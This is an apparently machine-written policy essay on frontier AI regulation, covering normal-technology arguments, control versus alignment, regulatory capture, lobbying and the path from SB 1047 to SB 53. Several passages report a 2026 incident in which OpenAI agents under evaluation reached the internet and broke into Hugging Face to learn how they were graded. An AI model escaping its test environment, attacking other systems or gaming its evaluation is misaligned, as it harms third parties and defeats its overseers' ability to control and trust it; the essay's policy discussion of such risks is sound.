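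The short history of AI gives him some support. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that the election manipulation many people expected from AI had not happened, while the harmful effects of AI companions surprised most observers. But they also find that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the AI of the following years very accurately but did much worse at predicting how society would respond. Rules for frontier developers depend mostly on predicting technical progress. For example, regulators can require tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without predicting how the public will use chatbots.

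Dickinson's history also relies on false alarms, such as the one over comic books, which turned out to be harmless. Asbestos and leaded petrol were harmful, and governments were slow to act on both. People draw opposite lessons even from the same technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that supporters of light regulation credit it with the growth of the internet economy, while others blame the lack of rules for social media's effects on mental health and democracy.

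The main reply to Thierer is that nobody could pay for some harms after they happen. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, uses this point to argue for licensing. Thierer's principle allows restrictions when the case for them is compelling, so its effect depends largely on what counts as evidence. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence on cyberattacks. For biological weapons, waiting for a demonstrated harm would mean waiting for an attack, and the obvious substitute is a laboratory test of what a model can do. Someone who wants evidence before restrictions therefore has a reason to support mandatory testing.

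Dickinson's reliance on existing law has a separate problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government stretches old laws to cover technologies they weren't written for, much as programmers patch old code until nobody can safely change it. The June restrictions on Anthropic are an example, since they relied on export controls, which Congress did not write to supervise domestic software releases. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find such "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. If Congress passes no law, a president may still intervene, with fewer limits on what he can do.

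### The wrong target

Narayanan and Kapoor object more to the aim of regulation than to regulation itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue that most of AI's risks arise when people use it. They conclude that the best protection is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in May 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really is normal, and concluded that its unforeseen abilities could justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it

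- restricts an activity because of anticipated harm,
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

They don't rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has. Licensing frontier models would have at least the first two.

They also doubt that restrictions would hold. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading for longer than that, a government would have to restrict published weights, then restrict paid access, and finally license each release. They cite US controls on encryption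 as a warning. The government limited exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed mandatory "backdoors" for the authorities. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor would instead give defenders more help. Software that searches for vulnerabilities automatically has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download it, including attackers, but defenders adopted it widely and had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to extend this kind of help to hospitals, schools and power grids. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs physical supplies and practical skill as well as information.

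These measures would help whichever model an attacker used, including a foreign or stolen one, but governments have mostly failed to take them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and blame a federal government that has become bad at ordinary policymaking. The comparison should therefore be between imperfect regulation and imperfect resilience. A few months' delay can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly relaxed about pre-release evaluations.

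Two months later, the July incidents exposed a gap in their approach. Hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the companies had not yet released the models involved in that summer's incidents. No customer had misused them, so rules for deployers would not have applied. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must also cover development and testing.

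Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede the point. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now want policymakers to clarify that companies are liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how AI companies organize themselves internally.

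Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with many safety researchers about the remedy. Alignment changes an AI system to make it less likely to act harmfully, while control restricts what the system can do from outside, such as by cutting off its internet access. They think companies' extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment, since known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed that control is sufficient without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it, which a law could require.

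They also claim that the incidents support their belief in gradual change, because the agents failed to hide their traces and the public reacted long before anyone suffered serious harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can only react to incidents that somebody discovers, and clumsy, visible incidents are weak evidence about how many careful ones went unnoticed. A duty to monitor agents and report incidents would make that number easier to estimate.

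The original argument is stronger for misuse by customers and criminals. No internal safeguard at OpenAI can stop someone who uses another company's model, so better defences are necessary whatever the law requires of developers. A Lawfare article argues for combining such defences with legal requirements for developers. Aviation law similarly covers aircraft design, pilot training and maintenance, without treating any one of them as a substitute for the others.

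### Feasibility

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, examine whether the most popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) would achieve their aims. They find two common faults: a rule may not fit the harm that prompted it, or it may serve one goal at the expense of another. They also warn that there is no technical consensus on how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness, and that it is unclear which part of government should enforce the rules.

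The laws and proposals of 2026 show how each instrument could fail:

- **Disclosure** helps only if someone can check the information and act on it. A reader of a transparency report under SB 53 can't repeat the company's tests.
- **Registration** requires a definition of what to register, and a training-compute threshold can include harmless models as well as miss dangerous ones.
- **Licensing** requires a standard of acceptable safety. Without one, officials would have to approve everything or refuse on instinct.
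- **Auditing** requires both a standard and an independent auditor. In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor and may hire a different one the next year.

The goals of regulation also conflict with each other. A full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack would let the public judge the developer, but it could also show an attacker what to do, so Illinois allows companies to publish redacted audit reports. Guha and colleagues expect such conflicts to become more visible as proposals become more concrete. This happened with the draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

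Some critics go further, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports their view that governing models is infeasible, ineffective and harmful to innovation and science. Guha and colleagues are more moderate, since they recommend ways to design better rules. Many of the missing methods may appear only once a law creates demand for them, because few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire one. Illinois gave auditors and developers until 2028 to prepare.

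In the meantime, if an audit can't detect a dangerous model but the public and the courts treat a pass as proof of safety, society may end up less careful than it would have been without the audit. A law can limit this risk by requiring auditors to state what they examined and what they couldn't determine, and by not giving developers immunity from lawsuits for passing.

### Concentration of power

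Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use its computers for a crime. A law that required such a guarantee would in practice stop developers from publishing their models. The companies that train models and the governments that supervise them would keep full access, while everyone else would get only limited products.

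The more powerful AI is, the worse this outcome becomes. If a model could help one group dominate others, a licensing system would decide who belonged to that group, and people who wanted power would have a strong reason to take over the licence holders or the licensing agency. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and keep the technology open, so that many people can understand it and build defences. Unlike most objections to regulation, his argument still applies if the most alarming forecasts are correct.

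*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that effective global rules are probably unachievable and that the US government should make clear it won't ban models with sophisticated cyber abilities. Otherwise, American defenders might have to rely on weaker or foreign models.

But openness helps attackers too, so Howard has to assume that defenders have the advantage when everyone has the same powerful tools. That may be true of software, where defenders can repair a flaw before attackers find it. It is much less plausible for pathogens, because a vaccine takes longer to produce and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

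A lack of regulation doesn't guarantee openness either. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and no law makes them share the result. A company could keep its most capable system for its own use, which would concentrate power even without a licensing system. SB 53's reports on internal use at least give the state some information about such systems. Howard's objection is strongest against licences and bans on open weights. It is much weaker against the three state laws, whose main duties fall only on large developers and leave them free to publish weights.

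### The timing problem

A dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) affects all of these arguments. While a technology is new, a government can steer it but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

Sceptics emphasize how little people know about a technology in its early stages. In their 2025 essay, quoted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. By the same reasoning, an AI safety law written too early would solve the wrong problems. Dickinson adds that an early law may become entrenched and lock in the designs that existed when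 legislators wrote it.

Supporters of regulation emphasize the risk that AI companies will become entrenched before governments act. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty tempts governments to wait, although waiting carries its own risks. There are signs that intervening is already getting harder. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company with roughly $400 billion of unavoidable bills would find it very hard to accept a pause, and a government would find it hard to impose one.

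The dilemma supports both sides, so it can't settle whether to regulate now, but it can help in choosing between kinds of rules. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more. A reporting duty with an expiry date fits this advice well, as does a staged release, in which a developer first gives a model to a limited group and can still withdraw it. Publishing the weights of a possibly dangerous model goes against the advice, as does setting up a large licensing agency whose staff and procedures would outlast the reasons for creating it.

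*Radical Optionality* similarly concludes that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI before they know exactly how they will use it. It assumes a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A reader who considers that very unlikely will see less reason to pay for the capacity. But skilled public testers would also be useful for much less dramatic risks, and a government can't hire and train them in the middle of a crisis.

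### Objections to any regulation and to particular designs

A law that only required large developers to test their models, publish the results and report serious incidents would not stop any release. The two-error argument would therefore hardly apply to it, and Howard's fear of a licensed elite would not apply directly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't can agree on some measures, including transparency and auditing requirements. Guha and colleagues would still ask whether anyone could use the published results, but that is a reason to write the law better.

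Thierer and Dickinson would still object, because they prefer general law to special statutes for a new technology. So would anyone who agrees with *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that politics will spoil even a sensible rule. Both objections apply to frontier regulation in any form. They are persuasive for ordinary harms, where courts can compensate victims and learn from each case. But general law has no obvious way to deal with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

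A light law could also lead to a stricter one. The staff and records that a government needs to enforce reporting rules would make licensing easier to introduce later, so an opponent of licensing may reasonably resist both. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of strong intervention to state where they would stop, such as whether they would restrict open weights or require approval for every release. Anthropic's proposal partly answers this by letting the government block only deployment, and only over four risks, though a later Congress could remove those limits. But the government can also escalate without a statute, as the administration did when it restricted models in June 2026. A statute that defined when officials may intervene, and let companies challenge them in court, could leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now.

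## The case that companies end up writing the rules

A statute can limit what officials do, but the companies it will bind can influence how legislators write it, because they usually know the most about the subject and have the most money at stake. Some people who fear this kind of regulatory capture conclude that governments shouldn't write any special rules for AI. Others want stricter rules and fear that the industry will block them.

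### Why a small industry can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claiming that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Few voters would spend a day studying oil policy to save $25, but a refiner could gain millions from the quota and had a strong reason to lobby for it. A politician who refused such favours would make enemies of several rich industries and earn little gratitude from voters who had barely noticed the cost.

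Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer a rule to a subsidy. New companies can enter and claim a share of a subsidy, but a rule that keeps them out leaves the whole gain with the existing firms. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had allowed no new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

Regulation may even benefit a different industry from the one it governs. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys set looser limits, since trucks threatened the railways less there. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that lawyers, schools, health-care companies and media firms all have an interest in turning a central AI regulator against a technology that threatens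 their work.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. When he tried to explain why some states licensed occupations such as barbering earlier than others, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules that help an industry can also win public support. While reviewing proposed federal regulations, he had been surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, the illegal liquor sellers who profit when a law closes bars and shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the same law because they object to drinking, and they give it a respectable public purpose.

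In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the large developers. Bootleggers ignored the liquor laws, but large developers would have to obey an AI safety law, so they would profit from it only if it hurt their rivals more. Yandle's theory also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. A mandatory test might prevent a disaster even if it also helped OpenAI, just as a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness while enriching bootleggers.

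### Influence through information and shared outlook

A regulator can favour an industry without taking a bribe or hoping for a job in it. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this "cultural capture". In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that American banks persuaded officials that deregulation was good for the public. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models. In return, the commission gained new oversight powers, but it hardly used them.

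According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's work, regulators are more easily persuaded by people who seem to belong to their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. All three sources of influence probably matter in frontier AI, where few people can evaluate the most capable models and many of those who can have worked for a developer. Developers' staff helped write the first full proposal for regulating frontier models, by Anderljung and colleagues.

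However, cultural capture is very hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that every regulatory decision has several possible causes and that nobody collects data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together. It is therefore hard to tell whether an official who agrees with a developer has fallen under its influence or heard a good argument.

Dependence on a company's information can have a similar effect. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, showed that in a very complex industry even a public-spirited regulator may favour companies because it needs their specialised knowledge. The public may still be better off than it would be with a ban or no regulation. An official who accepts OpenAI's own test results because the government can't repeat them is in this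 position. A more honest official would have the same problem, but the government might reduce it by hiring its own testers.

### What counts as evidence of capture

Critics often infer capture from the mere fact that a company benefits from a rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think this is far too quick. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore

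- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong,
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Famous examples often fail this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would gradually adopt the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, only records one man's prediction. Another supposed case is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. The refusal protected existing stations from competitors, but listeners and radio manufacturers also supported it.

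The hardest requirement is to define the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could compare an agency's decisions with the purposes of the statute it enforces. This works when companies influence an agency after a law has passed, but it helps little with frontier AI, because most of the lobbying so far has been about what the statutes should say.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a rule produces $100 million in benefits and costs $40 million. If lobbying destroys $30 million of the benefits, the public still gains $30 million and would lose from repeal. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If lobbying destroys $70 million, the rule does $10 million of net harm, and the government should abolish or replace it. They call this strong capture and suspect that it is rare. Showing that OpenAI or Anthropic influenced a law therefore doesn't show that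 the public would be better off without it.

Critics of AI policy use "capture" to describe two opposite problems. Some say that large developers want demanding rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them, which gives established companies a "moat". Others say that developers dilute the rules until they require almost nothing. A law that creates a lot of paperwork but little safety can have both problems. The remedies differ, however, because exempting small companies doesn't fix a weak rule, and strengthening a rule may make it harder for newcomers to compete.

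### The moat

The moat argument depends on fixed costs, which are the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a safety law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on staff, tests and audits. The table shows how much that would matter to three companies, and how the result would change if the law exempted developers with revenue of up to $500 million, the threshold in California's SB 53.

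| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the burden is 200 times as heavy for the smallest company as for the largest. The exemption removes that burden but creates a problem at the threshold. A company that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would spend all of the extra $20 million on compliance. It might prefer to grow more slowly or to sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties.

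The exemption is consistent with Stigler's observation that small firms have more influence in politics than they would have in an unregulated market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Regulation can therefore favour small companies too. Critics who expect the largest companies to write every rule for themselves leave out this part of Stigler's theory.

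An exemption based on revenue leaves a safety gap, because a company with few customers could still train a dangerous model with its investors' money. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law partly closes this gap by also covering developers with very large research budgets.

Revenue may also be the wrong measure of the burden. A start-up that earns $100 million a year but spends $1 billion, mostly on computing, would add only 2% to its spending by complying. The cost of computing would keep out far more competitors than the safety law would.

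Other safety costs grow with the size of the company. If monitoring models during training took 2% of a developer's computing budget, a company with a $5 billion budget would pay $100 million and one with a $100 million budget would pay $2 million, so the rule would give neither an advantage. Delay is more dangerous to newcomers. A start-up with enough cash for a year might not survive a six-month wait for approval, whereas a large developer could live on the income from its existing models. The moat argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure.

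A rule can be worth having even if it protects large companies from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even health and safety rules with net benefits can reduce competition. His examples are the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which he blames for the exit of many smaller banks. Most people would still want drugs to be tested. A heavier burden on small AI companies is a drawback of regulation, but it isn't by itself evidence that large companies wrote the rules.

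### Dilution

Moss and Carpenter think industries now try to weaken regulation, which they call "corrosive" capture, more often than they use it to keep out competitors. Stigler's reasoning explains corrosive capture just as well as it explains rules that keep out competitors. If a missing safety rule saves a developer $20 million a year and exposes each of hundreds of millions of people to a tiny risk, the developer will hire lobbyists and most of those people will do nothing.

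For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals too much at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, the management of information in 9, and influence through status and influence over the media in 7 each.

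These numbers reflect what experts believe companies do, not how often the companies succeed. An effective but secret method might come up less often than public lobbying. With 17 interviews, the difference between 9 and 7 means very little. The study appeared in October 2024, before California passed SB 53 and well before OpenAI began asking for stricter rules.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from academic literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", especially claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion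 of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The study shows how many forms corporate influence can take, but its total of 249 cases doesn't measure how much the companies changed the law. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a regulator. People with no stake in the industry also argue that regulation stifles innovation, some for the reasons Thierer and Dickinson give. Journalists probably write more about lobbying during a summit than in an ordinary month, which would raise the count, while newspapers may never report successful private lobbying. Few of the cases could meet Carpenter and Moss's three conditions without further evidence.

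### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The clearest American case of dilution is probably California's SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year.

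OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators made several changes that it wanted, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

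SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. OpenAI lobbied against this law too, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Dilution explains this history better than the moat theory does. OpenAI, Google and Meta openly wanted a weaker law than SB 1047, and California eventually passed one. This is good evidence that the companies meant to weaken the law and that it changed in their favour. The moat theory fits poorly because the companies should have welcomed SB 1047 if it had mainly protected large developers from competition.

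It is less clear that the companies caused the change, since start-up investors, some academics and several members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. Whether the public lost depends on whether the original bill would have worked. Someone who accepts Amodei's case for starting with transparency could prefer SB 53 without any sympathy for the industry. The history therefore supports the claim that the rules were weakened, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

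New York did something similar when it reduced the maximum fines in the RAISE Act to bring them closer to California's. Once one state has passed a mild law, companies can ask other states to match it for the sake of consistency, which sounds much more reasonable than asking for leniency.

### The EU Code of Practice

OpenAI lobbied the EU not to classify general-purpose systems such as its GPT models as "high-risk" under the AI Act, a category with much stricter requirements. In 2024 and 2025, independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. About a thousand participants commented, but model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access.

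The text did become milder in places. For example, large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the list of risks developers had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. But the final code still generally called for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, and Meta refused to sign it.

This looks like partial dilution. The workshops may have weakened the code, and they may also have corrected requirements that nobody could meet, which would fit McCarty's argument about complex industries. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know which company asked for each change and what technical reason it gave.

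### Lobbying and elections

Stigler wrote that an industry gets regulation by giving a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. AI developers have few votes to offer but plenty of money. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023.

Much larger sums have since gone into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on election campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Election results alone are a poor measure of what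 the money achieves, because a campaign like this can deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills even if its target wins.

Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a donation of that size is 0.1% of revenue, the same as the annual compliance cost in the earlier example. If supporting candidates allowed a developer to avoid that cost, it would recover its donation within a year.

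Leading the Future's campaign fits the dilution story, at least as an attempt. Anthropic's donation supports candidates who want more rules, which doesn't fit that story, and it fits the moat story only if those rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Stigler's theory is less informative when the largest companies in an industry pay for opposite policies. Their disagreement gives legislators somewhat more freedom, because a politician who offends one rich developer may win the support of another, but it doesn't help people whose concerns no developer shares.

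### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI made the request a month after learning that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

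Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who argued that the additional costs could create a moat against smaller competitors. AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, so Kimura might profit from the rules he was criticising. He also said that the protections could be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. In 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state requirements, OpenAI had made a similar point about compliance costs in a letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

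As long as SB 53's revenue threshold remains, the new duties would mostly not apply to the start-ups Kimura described. His argument would become much stronger if California later extended the duties to smaller companies. For now, the likely losers are developers with revenue somewhat above $500 million and large rivals that have spent less on security.

OpenAI has a further reason to want the rules. It says its new safeguards have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, American limits on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and he inferred that they liked having a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could also explain why a rule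 survives.

OpenAI's motive is similarly hard to isolate. If its rivals' models could also break into other companies, supporters of regulation would want those rivals to pay for monitoring. The request clearly would not dilute the rules, though it could give OpenAI an advantage. Nobody has shown that it would move the law away from the public interest, so the charge of capture remains unproven.

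### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic has faced accusations for longer that it supports regulation to hold back competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that harmed start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. The exemption is a good answer to the claim about small start-ups, but a less convincing one for a medium-sized competitor, which would have to hire evaluators and write risk reports, while Anthropic already has the staff for this work.

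Some of Anthropic's proposals would also work against its own commercial interests. The power to block releases would apply to Anthropic as much as to its rivals. If some customers choose Anthropic because they consider it unusually careful, a law requiring every developer to be careful would reduce that advantage. On SB 1047, however, Anthropic sought a weaker bill before giving the amended version qualified support. Its conduct therefore provides some evidence that it tries to weaken regulation and some that it tries to use it to hold back competitors, but not enough to show that either is its general strategy.

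### The use of "capture" against regulation

Dickinson sees regulatory capture as another reason to rely on general law. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any statute meant to constrain them, because they care about its details much more than the average voter does. A broad rule against negligence or fraud applies to every industry, so AI developers have less chance to write it for their own benefit.

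The same reasoning can be used to protect the industry from any rules. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who casually allege capture often demand that governments abandon regulations they could reform. A developer that wants no safety law can warn that the law would favour its largest competitors, and sound like a defender of small business. If careless development is profitable, developers also gain when the government does nothing, while everyone else bears the risk, which is the pattern of concentrated gains and scattered losses that Stigler described.

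General law isn't safe from influence either. Kwak describes the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, so under federal law Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where its credit card business was located. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. A federal AI agency with the power to preempt state law could protect developers from lawsuits in much the same way.

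Dickinson's argument is stronger against detailed requirements that only experts can understand. A company can hide a favour in a technical definition much more easily than in a short rule requiring it to report every break-in by its models. That is a reason to keep statutes simple and examine definitions closely, including the state laws' narrow definition of a reportable incident.

### Safeguards

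Showing that capture occurred requires knowing what companies asked for and what they received. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for dealings between governments and industry, and Wei and colleagues call for more transparency and stricter ethics requirements. A simple version would require officials to disclose their meetings with developers and publish any text the developers proposed. Journalists and rival companies could then compare the proposals with the final law. Officials would have to keep some details confidential, such as an unfixed security flaw, but they could still disclose that the meeting took place.

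Cooling-off periods bar officials from taking jobs in the industry they regulated until some time after they leave the government, which gives them less reason to please a future employer. But frontier developers are the most obvious employers for someone who knows how to test a frontier model, so a researcher who expected to be shut out of the industry for two years might never join the government. A short ban on working for the particular companies an official supervised would deter fewer recruits than a ban on the whole industry.

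A government that employs its own experts also depends less on company information. In a comparison of several American agencies, reported by Moss and Carpenter, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that the Food and Drug Administration and two other public health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and were relatively independent of the industries they regulated. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives was much less independent of gun dealers. McCarty recommends government career paths that don't lead through the regulated industry, and Wei and colleagues propose independent funding for AI research and policy work. These measures cost more than a disclosure rule, but they are the only ones here that would let officials check whether a developer's technical objection was true.

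Even an agency with expertise may have nobody arguing for the public, so a government could pay an advocate to represent people outside the industry when the agency writes its rules. Moss and Carpenter cite Daniel Schwarcz's finding that such programmes work best when the advocates have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. A common purpose is difficult to find in AI, because an artist worried about copyright and a biologist worried about pathogens may want different rules. Separate advocates for catastrophic risk and for consumers might do better than one office for both. Kwak suggests an internal "devil's advocate" to argue against the view that the agency's staff share.

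Courts can overturn a captured decision only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A developer can easily show that a strict rule costs it money, but a member of the public would struggle to show that a weak rule had increased her own risk of dying in a pandemic. Court review therefore protects companies from excessive rules more reliably than it protects the public from diluted ones. In Moss and Carpenter's book, the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews federal regulations should also examine cases in which agencies fail to act. For frontier AI, the office could ask why an agency had never used its power to inspect a developer.

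Publicity can also overcome a powerful industry. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the objections of chemical companies, after newspapers and television covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York. The Hugging Face attack seems to have had a similar but smaller effect on AI policy. But public attention fades quickly, while companies can lobby every year, so a legislature that wants lasting protection has to create it while people are still paying attention.

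Dividing authority between several regulators makes capture harder, because a company has to win over each of them. It can also spread scarce experts so thinly that every regulator depends on the industry for information. Governments could avoid part of this problem in frontier AI by leaving technical testing to a well-staffed federal body and letting the states enforce their own requirements. A federal floor, which allows stricter state rules, would preserve that arrangement, since a developer that had weakened the national rules would still face regulators in California, New York and Illinois. Under a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, the developer would only need to weaken the national ones.

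## The case for liability, insurance and private auditors

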